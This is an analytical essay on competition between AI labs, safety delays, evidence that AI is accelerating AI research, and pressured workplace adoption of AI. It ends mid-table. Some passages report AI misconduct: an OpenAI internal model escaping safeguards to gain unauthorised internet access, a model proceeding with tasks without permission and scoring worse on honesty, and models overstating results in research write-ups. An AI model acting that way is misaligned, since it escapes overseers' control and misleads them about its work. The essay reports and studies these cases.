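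The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. People who had tested its models blamed competitive pressure. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said it took two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be true, because a company that tests more efficiently can use the time it saves to check more things or to release sooner. The testers thought OpenAI had mostly chosen to release sooner.

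### Safety policies that mention rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written safety policies that let them adjust their safeguards in response to competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar exception. Anthropic reasoned that if someone else was already creating a serious risk, lowering its own safeguards would add little to it.

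That reasoning may be correct for each lab and still be dangerous for all of them. If three labs have such an exception, the least careful competitor can loosen the requirements at all three. The exceptions fit the second version of the two-company game, in which a company prefers to wait but rushes if its rival does. They show how the companies expect to behave, but a company could have one for years without using it.

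In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to train models only if adequate safeguards were already in place. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the clearest case of a company saying that rivals had made it less cautious than it had planned to be.

Executives also talk about rivalry when they defend their spending. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but being late to superintelligence would be worse. Fear of coming second would explain both statements. But Pichai also pointed out that Alphabet could use spare data centres for its other businesses,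 and a company with no competitors could make the same argument for building too much.

Employees have less reason to flatter investors. In July 2026, 1,224 people at frontier labs signed an open letter saying that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to help develop ways of pacing it, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Many of the signatories help decide how fast their companies go, so their view of the pressure is better evidence than an outsider's.

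### Times when companies slowed down

Labs have sometimes delayed releases even though rivals were close. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of market pressure.

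Anthropic later held back a much stronger model, Mythos, from February to June 2026, a long delay in an industry where labs release new models every few weeks. Amodei wrote that the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If Amodei's account is right, a lab that is well ahead has room for a long delay, which is what Fudenberg and Koh would expect of a leader.

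OpenAI has also accepted delays. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, after an internal model got past its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. About a week later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty. The model was also more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

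The cancelled release is weaker evidence of restraint than the pause. Altman described the cancellation as a normal decision not to ship a model that users wouldn't like, so OpenAI may have had no commercial reason to rush it. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and planned to use the same base model for later versions. The pause stopped work on models that OpenAI wanted to build. But OpenAI had just had an embarrassing incident in which it lost control of a model, and it may have slowed down mainly to prevent another such incident.

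Thezvi suggested that Anthropic was in a position to reciprocate by not releasing a new top-level model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own top model or someone else caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google had started releasing its Gemini 4 models by then, so Anthropic could have been responding to a competitor or following its own schedule.

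Leading labs have also begun to cooperate. thezvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027. Unenforced shared standards would do little for companies in the first version of the two-company game. They could help more in the second version, where each company wants to know that the others are being careful.

### Anthropic's delay and its rivals' reactions

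On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

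Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic is using the pause to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up systems to protect its models from theft. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

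Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December, however, that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The two judgements are compatible. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, it could lose half its lead in six weeks. The rest of the world gains much less time, because other labs carry on and Anthropic continues its smaller experiments. Final training runs use only a small part of a lab's research compute, so postponing one leaves most of the research untouched. Restraint by one lab also achieves little in Gan's model. If one of his three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule.

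Tech Trenches doubted that the announcement deserved much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or will be able to confirm when training starts. The company had also told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and it kept releasing products all autumn. Tech Trenches accepted that some delay took place, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. It objected to Anthropic alone deciding how long the delay lasts and what counts as safety research during the 14-day wait.

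Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, since the shares had fallen the week before, and MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes, so funds that track them had to buy shares that day. Still, investors who believed that a six-week delay could lose Anthropic the race would have had good reason to sell.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI didn't announce a new delay in response to Amodei's essay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported on both essays. The timing suggests a reply, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already presented part of the proposal on November 22.

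According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. They proposed that labs agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It promised to publish its own figures even though competitors could learn from them.

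Publishing perplexity scores could shorten the time a lab can hide a lead. But Pachocki admitted that the scores are hard to compare between labs and miss some improvements in reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them from its private code. The essay named nobody to verify the thresholds and set no penalty for ignoring them. Amodei, by contrast, wants government agencies or licensed testers to be able to stop a model's training or release.

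Google had not announced a matching delay by December 5. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, all before Amodei's announcement, so those releases don't show how Google reacted to it. If Google postpones or hurries its next model, outsiders will learn of it only months later, if at all.

### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. One was "competitive dynamics", which they defined as developers or states rushing out AI systems for strategic or economic advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe ones. The survey ran from September to November 2025 as a three-round Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers.

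Assuming that companies and governments carry on as usual, the experts rated the likely harm from competitive dynamics at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030, falling to 7% with practical, affordable countermeasures. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, so the experts seem to think competition is the easier of the two problems to reduce. They weren't asked which countermeasures would work.

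Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The financial threshold is fairly low for this industry, since Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than twice that on capital assets in one quarter of 2026. Participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about. Such specialists tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than forecasters with a good record. The definition of the risk also groups companies with states, so the answers don't show how much of the danger the experts attributed to companies.

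The study is evidence that many specialists take racing seriously, and some mentioned the advantage of moving first when they explained their ratings. But the specialists rated how much harm a race would do, so the study can't show whether companies are going faster than they would like.

### A race or a shared opportunity

Suppose that rushing earns a company 12 and waiting earns it 10, whatever its rival does. Both companies will rush, and an observer will see the same releases and spending as in the first game. But neither company would want an agreement to wait, since each would then earn 10 instead of 12. They are pursuing the same opportunity, like two farmers who both harvest before a storm.

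Much of what labs do fits this description as well as it fits a race. Better models bring in customers, and a lab with large fixed contracts for computing power wants revenue soon even if it has no close competitor. OpenAI says it wants an industry in which many companies succeed, not a race with one winner, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. If several labs can make a good profit, a lab loses less by coming second and has less reason to rush.

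The labs' requests for common limits suggest that competition makes them move faster than they would like, but such limits can also protect companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said that Amodei's proposals would let established labs write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reported. A lab's willingness to accept a rule that reduces its own lead would be better evidence that it feels trapped in a race.

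The most useful data would be the release dates and testing schedules that labs set internally before a rival surprised them. If labs are racing, they should bring releases forward or cut tests after a competitor releases an unexpectedly strong model, and give themselves more time when a competitor has a setback, as OpenAI did in September 2026. If they are instead pursuing the same opportunity, a rival's setback should barely affect their schedules, or might even speed them up by bringing them new customers.

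Nobody outside the labs has these schedules. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and these staff could record the planned dates in confidence. METR would then need to publish only the average change after each surprise, which would reveal very little to competitors about Anthropic's next model.

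## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A lab can use its best model to help build the next one. The model writes code, plans experiments and analyses the results, and some of those experiments reveal ways to get a better model from the same chips. The better model then takes over more of the work. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, although many reserve the term for AI that designs its successor without human help. Unlike feedback through sales or credit, which needs new money in every round, this loop could in principle speed up without anyone buying more chips.

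### Automated research as a goal

Anthropic calls the goal "closing the loop" in its prospectus. According to thezvi, the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't reach that goal. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning alone means little. But anyone who read it before buying shares knew that some of the money would go toward closing the loop.

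In October 2025, Sam Altman announced OpenAI's goal of having an automated "research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The company has since said that it is "making strong progress" towards the second target, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The number of chips is the most telling detail, because it means OpenAI planned to use a large block of compute for automated research rather than for customers.

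### When progress speeds up by itself

Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so extra effort from AI may only make up for the growing difficulty. A lab's efficiency is how much AI work it gets from a given chip, and s is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Imagine a lab with a fixed set of chips, where AI does all the research. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research a month. But the next doubling of efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/s), so:

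time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/s − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take:

| s | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.6 months | 9.5 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 4 months |

When s is below one, models keep improving but the acceleration fades. When s is above one, each doubling comes sooner than the last until the lab reaches a physical limit or runs short of something else. Epoch AI's earlier estimates for other software, such as chess programs and image recognition, ranged from below one to above one.

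Research also needs compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI quadruples a lab's total labour, counting work by both people and AI, but research compute stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. It becomes four times as fast only if compute quadruples too.

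This makes acceleration without new chips harder. Doubling efficiency in the imaginary lab would double its labour but not the number of experiments it could run, so research effort would rise only 1.46-fold. Progress would then speed up by itself only if s were above about 1.8. The threshold stays at one if better methods reduce the compute needed for each experiment at the same rate. That is plausible for ideas that a lab can test on small models, but the benefits of some ideas appear only in very large ones.

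Other parts of research can also hold progress back. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in early 2026 that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but that this made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

### A loop through the whole economy

Epoch AI's GATE model describes a much wider loop. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set it out in *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation*. It has three connected parts. In the first, money buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and software, which together determine effective compute:

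effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

In the second part, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks as effective compute grows. In the third, automation raises output, and an investor decides how much to consume and how much to reinvest in AI. Building too fast is expensive, so the investor spreads the investment over several years.

The model's main result is that investing many times what companies spent on AI in 2025 would have been worthwhile. In the model, economic growth also speeds up long before AI can do every task. The worthwhile investment is so large because workers worldwide earn more than $50 trillion a year. If AI could do a tenth of that work, its output would be worth about $5 trillion a year, enough to justify several trillion dollars of data centres. The tasks that AI can't do limit the gains. For example, a builder who gets architectural drawings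 instantly still has to wait for the concrete to set.

GATE is better at showing what would justify a huge buildout than at predicting one. In the model's basic version, the investor knows that enough effective compute will automate the economy, which real investors doubt. The investor also counts the benefits to everyone, while a real lab has to share them with customers and competitors. The model leaves out most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as regulation and the time organisations need to change. Actual spending, at about $1 trillion in 2026, is still far below the model's optimal level. Companies may be less confident than GATE's investor, or unable to build any faster.

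### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence of the narrower loop comes from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR compared the scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, on a combined index of benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

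METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarised METR's argument that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR said in the report that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

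According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to grade, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. There is also some evidence for another cause. In April 2026 Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their arrival changed how labs trained models, and such a change can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

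Anthropic's employees report much larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, 12 times as much labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast even without extra compute, which is above the top of METR's range. Doubling the speed of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour. In March, 130 employees gave a median estimate close to that, a fourfold gain in output, although Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, according to The Decoder.

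The company's code output grew even more, with its developers producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the quality and wordiness of the code hadn't changed. Some of his colleagues disagree. Agents can easily write long programs where people would have written short ones, or code for experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running.

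Tadepalli accepts that AI development has sped up but disputes how much of the acceleration came from AI. As AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule this out. If labour and research compute grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the result in the formula. Applying that to METR's 80% makes AI responsible for about 44% of the acceleration, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

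Anthropic's accounts are not enough to determine whether AI is speeding up its own development. The company's spending on research and internal use rose about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but that includes the compute Claude uses when it works as a researcher. Anthropic's total compute spending had also already been growing about fourfold a year, so some of the increase continued an existing trend.

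Most of Anthropic's research is still a collaboration between people and AI. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and took part in more than 90%. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go 1.35 times as fast, so most of a doubling in speed would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say by how much.

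### Google and OpenAI report less

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its AI development. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

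Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported. He used the term broadly to mean AI that helps build its successors. Both statements can be true, because if research gets harder every year, a lab could depend heavily on AI just to keep improving at its old rate. The October report is still better evidence about acceleration, because it rests on a measured trend and Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement.

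OpenAI's account falls between Anthropic's and Google's. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company's pretraining progress had accelerated steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

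Epoch AI found that OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, valued at the prices customers pay. This growth can't last long, because nine months of it would raise usage 512-fold, while the amount of new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles in about the same time. Usage also measures the resources put into research rather than the progress made. If an engineer runs ten agents on a problem that one could have solved, usage is ten times as high without any additional progress.

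### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Controlled tests can isolate individual research skills, which a lab's overall progress mixes together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that differences in programming skill didn't affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the model with the best human attempt at each task. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

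This evidence matters because it concerns the bottleneck that could stop the feedback loop. By Greenblatt's formula, a lab whose experiments all became 2.3 times as informative would progress about 45% faster with the same chips and researchers. But real research involves choosing the problem as well as the experiments, and a lab's own staff may know far more about its models than recruited experts do.

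AI did much worse when it had to invent something. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Both ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

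An earlier test also found a gap between agents' engineering and research abilities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already investigated but not published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. A lab that relied on such agents without people to check them could use a lot of compute following up false discoveries.

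These tests fit METR's conclusion, as McCandlish summarised it, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. They also suggest that AI could still speed up a lab's work if people supply the main ideas, by testing those ideas sooner and with less compute. The number of good ideas people have would then limit the gain, until AI can produce those too.

### Better algorithms and more chips

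In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in model capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically estimated that training these models took much more compute.

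He also compared models' scores on Anthropic's index with their pretraining loss, which, like perplexity, is lower when a model predicts text better. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Most of these gains came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and also uses compute. The comparison therefore shows that pretraining matters less than many people assumed, but not that the models improved without additional compute.

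Epoch AI estimates that developers need about one-sixth as much training compute each year as they did the year before to reach the same capability.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small by the standards of the buildout. By Denain and Wu's method, it would take about 112 million chip-hours and cost $225 million with chips running at a quarter of their peak speed. That is 2.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. The chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have finished the run in about four days. Reinforcement learning leaves chips idle more often, and at a tenth of peak speed the run would cost $560 million and take about ten days.

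Anthropic's extra capacity is therefore going to customers, to agents working inside the company and to experiments that produce better algorithms, with very little going to larger final training runs. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The contrast between algorithms and compute is partly misleading, because labs use compute to find better algorithms.

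Some improvements also help much only at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows as models get larger. A lab with few chips might have tested both and seen little reason to switch.

None of this proves that each new data centre improves algorithms much. A lab presumably runs its most promising experiments first, so doubling the number should teach it less than twice as much. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research compute alone makes progress only about 37% faster. Doubling it again makes progress another 37% faster but costs twice as much as the first doubling. A lab can still find the extra compute worthwhile if being first is valuable enough, or if AI is producing more ideas than the lab's current chips can test.

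Labs have also increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that once a few labs hold most of the world's AI compute, theirs can grow only as fast as the total. Building more compute would then matter much more than it does now to the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

### How strong the loop is today

Progress at Anthropic is probably between 1.4 and 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The lower figure assumes that AI accounts for 44% of a doubling in the pace of progress, as in the calculation based on Tadepalli's argument, and the higher one uses METR's 80%. Both figures assume that the pace has doubled, which is uncertain. Google's figures suggest little or no acceleration at its lab, and OpenAI attributes only a minor part of its own acceleration to automation.

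If AI made research twice as fast and then added nothing more, Anthropic would make two years' progress every year, but its pace would stay constant. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each new model must raise the speed again. There is a hint of this in Anthropic's data, since its estimate of the speed-up was 1.7-fold before METR added newer internal models and got 1.9. But METR's confidence interval starts at 1.5, so the difference may be noise.

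The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the tasks still left to people will be no harder to automate than the ones AI already does, but the failed attempts to invent a training method suggest that some will be. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident in its conclusion.

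For now, using AI to speed up AI development gives labs a reason to want more chips. AI agents need compute to run and to test their ideas, so a lab whose AI gets better at research can use a larger data centre. AI could eventually keep speeding up its own development on a fixed stock of chips if it improved algorithms quickly enough, but no lab has demonstrated this yet.

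## Whether organisations and workers adopt AI by choice or under pressure

Labs use their own models to help build better ones. Other organisations have more mixed reasons. A company may buy AI because it saves money, because its investors expect it to, or because its competitors already have it. An employee may use AI because it helps, because a manager counts log-ins, or because colleagues who use it look faster. A lab earns the same revenue in every case, but sales that come from pressure are weaker evidence that customers benefit, and some could disappear when the pressure eases.

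### From investors to chief executives

Many institutional investors expect returns from AI sooner than the chief executives of large companies do. The advisory firm Teneo's *Vision 2026 CEO and Investor Outlook Survey* covered more than 350 chief executives of public companies and 400 institutional investors. TechSpot reported that 53% of the investors expected AI projects to pay off within six months, while the vast majority of chief executives at companies with revenue of $10 billion or more thought it would take longer. In a July 2026 survey by the consulting firm BCG, 87% of investors expected AI to improve companies' fundamentals materially within two years, though 56% thought the market was too optimistic. These surveys measure expectations, and investors with high hopes for AI may never press boards to act.

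Pressure from boards on chief executives is better documented. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. According to The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI*, 61% of the chief executives said their boards were pushing AI too fast, and more than half said hype was distorting the board's judgement. About three quarters of the directors thought they knew enough about AI, but nearly 40% of the chief executives disagreed. The chief executives' answers may be biased, since boards can dismiss them. The stock market can explain only part of the pressure they described, because 76% of respondents came from private companies.

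Many chief executives also think their jobs depend on AI. BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026) asked 640 of them whether their "job stability depends on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026", and half said yes. In a Harris Poll for Dataiku, 80% said their role would be at risk by the end of 2026 if their AI strategy failed, Fair Play Talks reported. Failure of any major strategy puts a chief executive at risk, so the Harris wording makes a yes more likely. Dataiku sells AI software and BCG sells advice on AI, so both gain when executives worry. Worried executives might also adopt AI more carefully, since a rushed project that fails could get them fired.

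### Investing for fear of falling behind

In IBM's 2025 survey of chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value, according to ICT Business' *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles*. Only 37% thought it was better to be fast and wrong than right and slow, so at least 27% must have invested early because of that risk without believing that speed was the better policy. This is good evidence of pressure, although the question covered technology in general, not only AI. The executives also said that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return.

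The IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed 2,000 chief executives between February and April 2026 for *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026). In 2024, 49% had predicted that growth would be the main aim of their AI investment by 2026, but only 10% said in 2026 that it was. Part of the gap may be due to IBM changing its definition from generative AI to agentic AI in the meantime. In the 2026 survey, 72% expected growth to be the main aim by 2030.

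Few chief executives have cut back because of disappointing results. BCG (2026) found in January that 94% would keep investing at the same level or more even if AI didn't pay off within a year. That answer could reflect either patience or fear, but the regional differences are more informative. About three quarters of chief executives in India and Greater China were confident that AI would pay off, compared with 52% in the United States and 44% in Britain. Western executives were also more likely to say they were investing to avoid falling behind or because they felt pressure, so fear seems to matter more where confidence is lower.

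### Orders, reviews and usage targets

Surveys rarely ask managers how hard executives push them to use AI, but some executives have put their instructions in writing. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a "baseline expectation". Teams had to show why AI couldn't do the work before they could hire, which put pressure on their managers. Shopify would also add questions about AI use to its performance reviews.

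Other companies have gone further. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that a senior Microsoft executive had told managers to consider AI use when assessing staff. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had dismissed engineers who had no good reason for missing his deadline to start using AI coding tools. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture was recording some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools and had told managers that promotion to leadership would require regular use.

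*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used surveys from late 2023 and 2024 to study 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. Most employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots. Of the workers who were encouraged, 83% had used one, compared with 47% of the others. If encouragement caused the whole difference, 47 of every 83 users who were encouraged would have used a chatbot anyway. The true effect of encouragement is probably smaller, because employers are more likely to encourage AI where it is useful.

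A usage target can raise adoption without raising output. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees use AI every week, and it saves each of them two hours. The company then tells everyone to use it at least once a week. Another 50 people comply by asking a chatbot to polish an email, which takes each of them six minutes and saves no time. Measured adoption rises from 40% to 90%, while the net time saved falls from 80 hours a week to 75.

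The target could still be sensible, because people often have to try a tool before they know what it can do. If three of those 50 people discover a use that saves each of them two hours a week, the company gains six hours, more than the five it lost. The case for a target depends on how many reluctant users find something worthwhile, which log-in counts don't measure. The monitoring company ActivTrak tracked 120,620 workers and reported in July 2026 that only 2% had reached the stage where AI transforms how they work, as cited in *Adoption Telemetry* (2026).

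Token leaderboards rank employees by how much text and code they have AI models process, which can reward wasteful use. An engineer who has an agent check the same program five times instead of once uses about five times as many tokens and may end up with an identical program. If one check costs $50, the employer pays $250. The AI lab reports more revenue, and its cloud supplier sees higher demand for chips. That demand can help justify new data centres even when the extra use produces nothing.

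### Adding AI to software people already have

Bundling gives people AI without their having to choose it. Until January 2025, a business on Google's standard office plan paid $12 a month per employee and could add Gemini, Google's AI model, for another $20 each. Google then included Gemini in the plan for everyone and raised the price to $14. A company with 100 employees, ten of whom had Gemini, would have paid $1,400 a month both before and after the change. The number of its employees with paid access to AI would have risen from ten to 100 without the company deciding anything.

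This company gets a good deal if even a few more of its employees find Gemini useful, while a company where nobody wanted it pays an extra $200 a month. You can't tell the two apart from Google's revenue from the plan or from a survey that asks whether a business pays for AI.

Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to its office software for home users and raised the price. In Australia, a personal subscription rose from A$109 to A$159 a year. The country's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had failed to tell some 2.7 million customers that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. The number of customers who chose the cheaper plan once they knew about it would be much better evidence of demand for Copilot than the number who had Copilot before they knew.

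### When other users create the pressure

People can feel pressure even if no manager or seller applies any. Positional pressure occurs when someone uses AI because others do, and would prefer that fewer of them did. Suppose using AI costs a student 2 points of well-being because she learns less. Going without it costs her 5 points multiplied by s, the share of her classmates who use it, because she falls behind them. She starts using AI when:

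5s > 2, or s > 40%

The first students in a class to use AI are typically those who benefit from it whatever others do. Once they bring the share of users above 40%, a more reluctant student joins them. If the whole class ends up using AI, she is 2 points worse off than if it didn't exist, but she would lose 5 points by staying out. A count of users doesn't distinguish her from the students who would have used AI anyway.

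Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment that can distinguish choice from pressure. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They asked again, telling students to assume that the other participants at their university would also receive offers to stop. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to stop, themselves included. The experimenters later drew an amount at random and made a real offer to students whose answers implied they would accept it.

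| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
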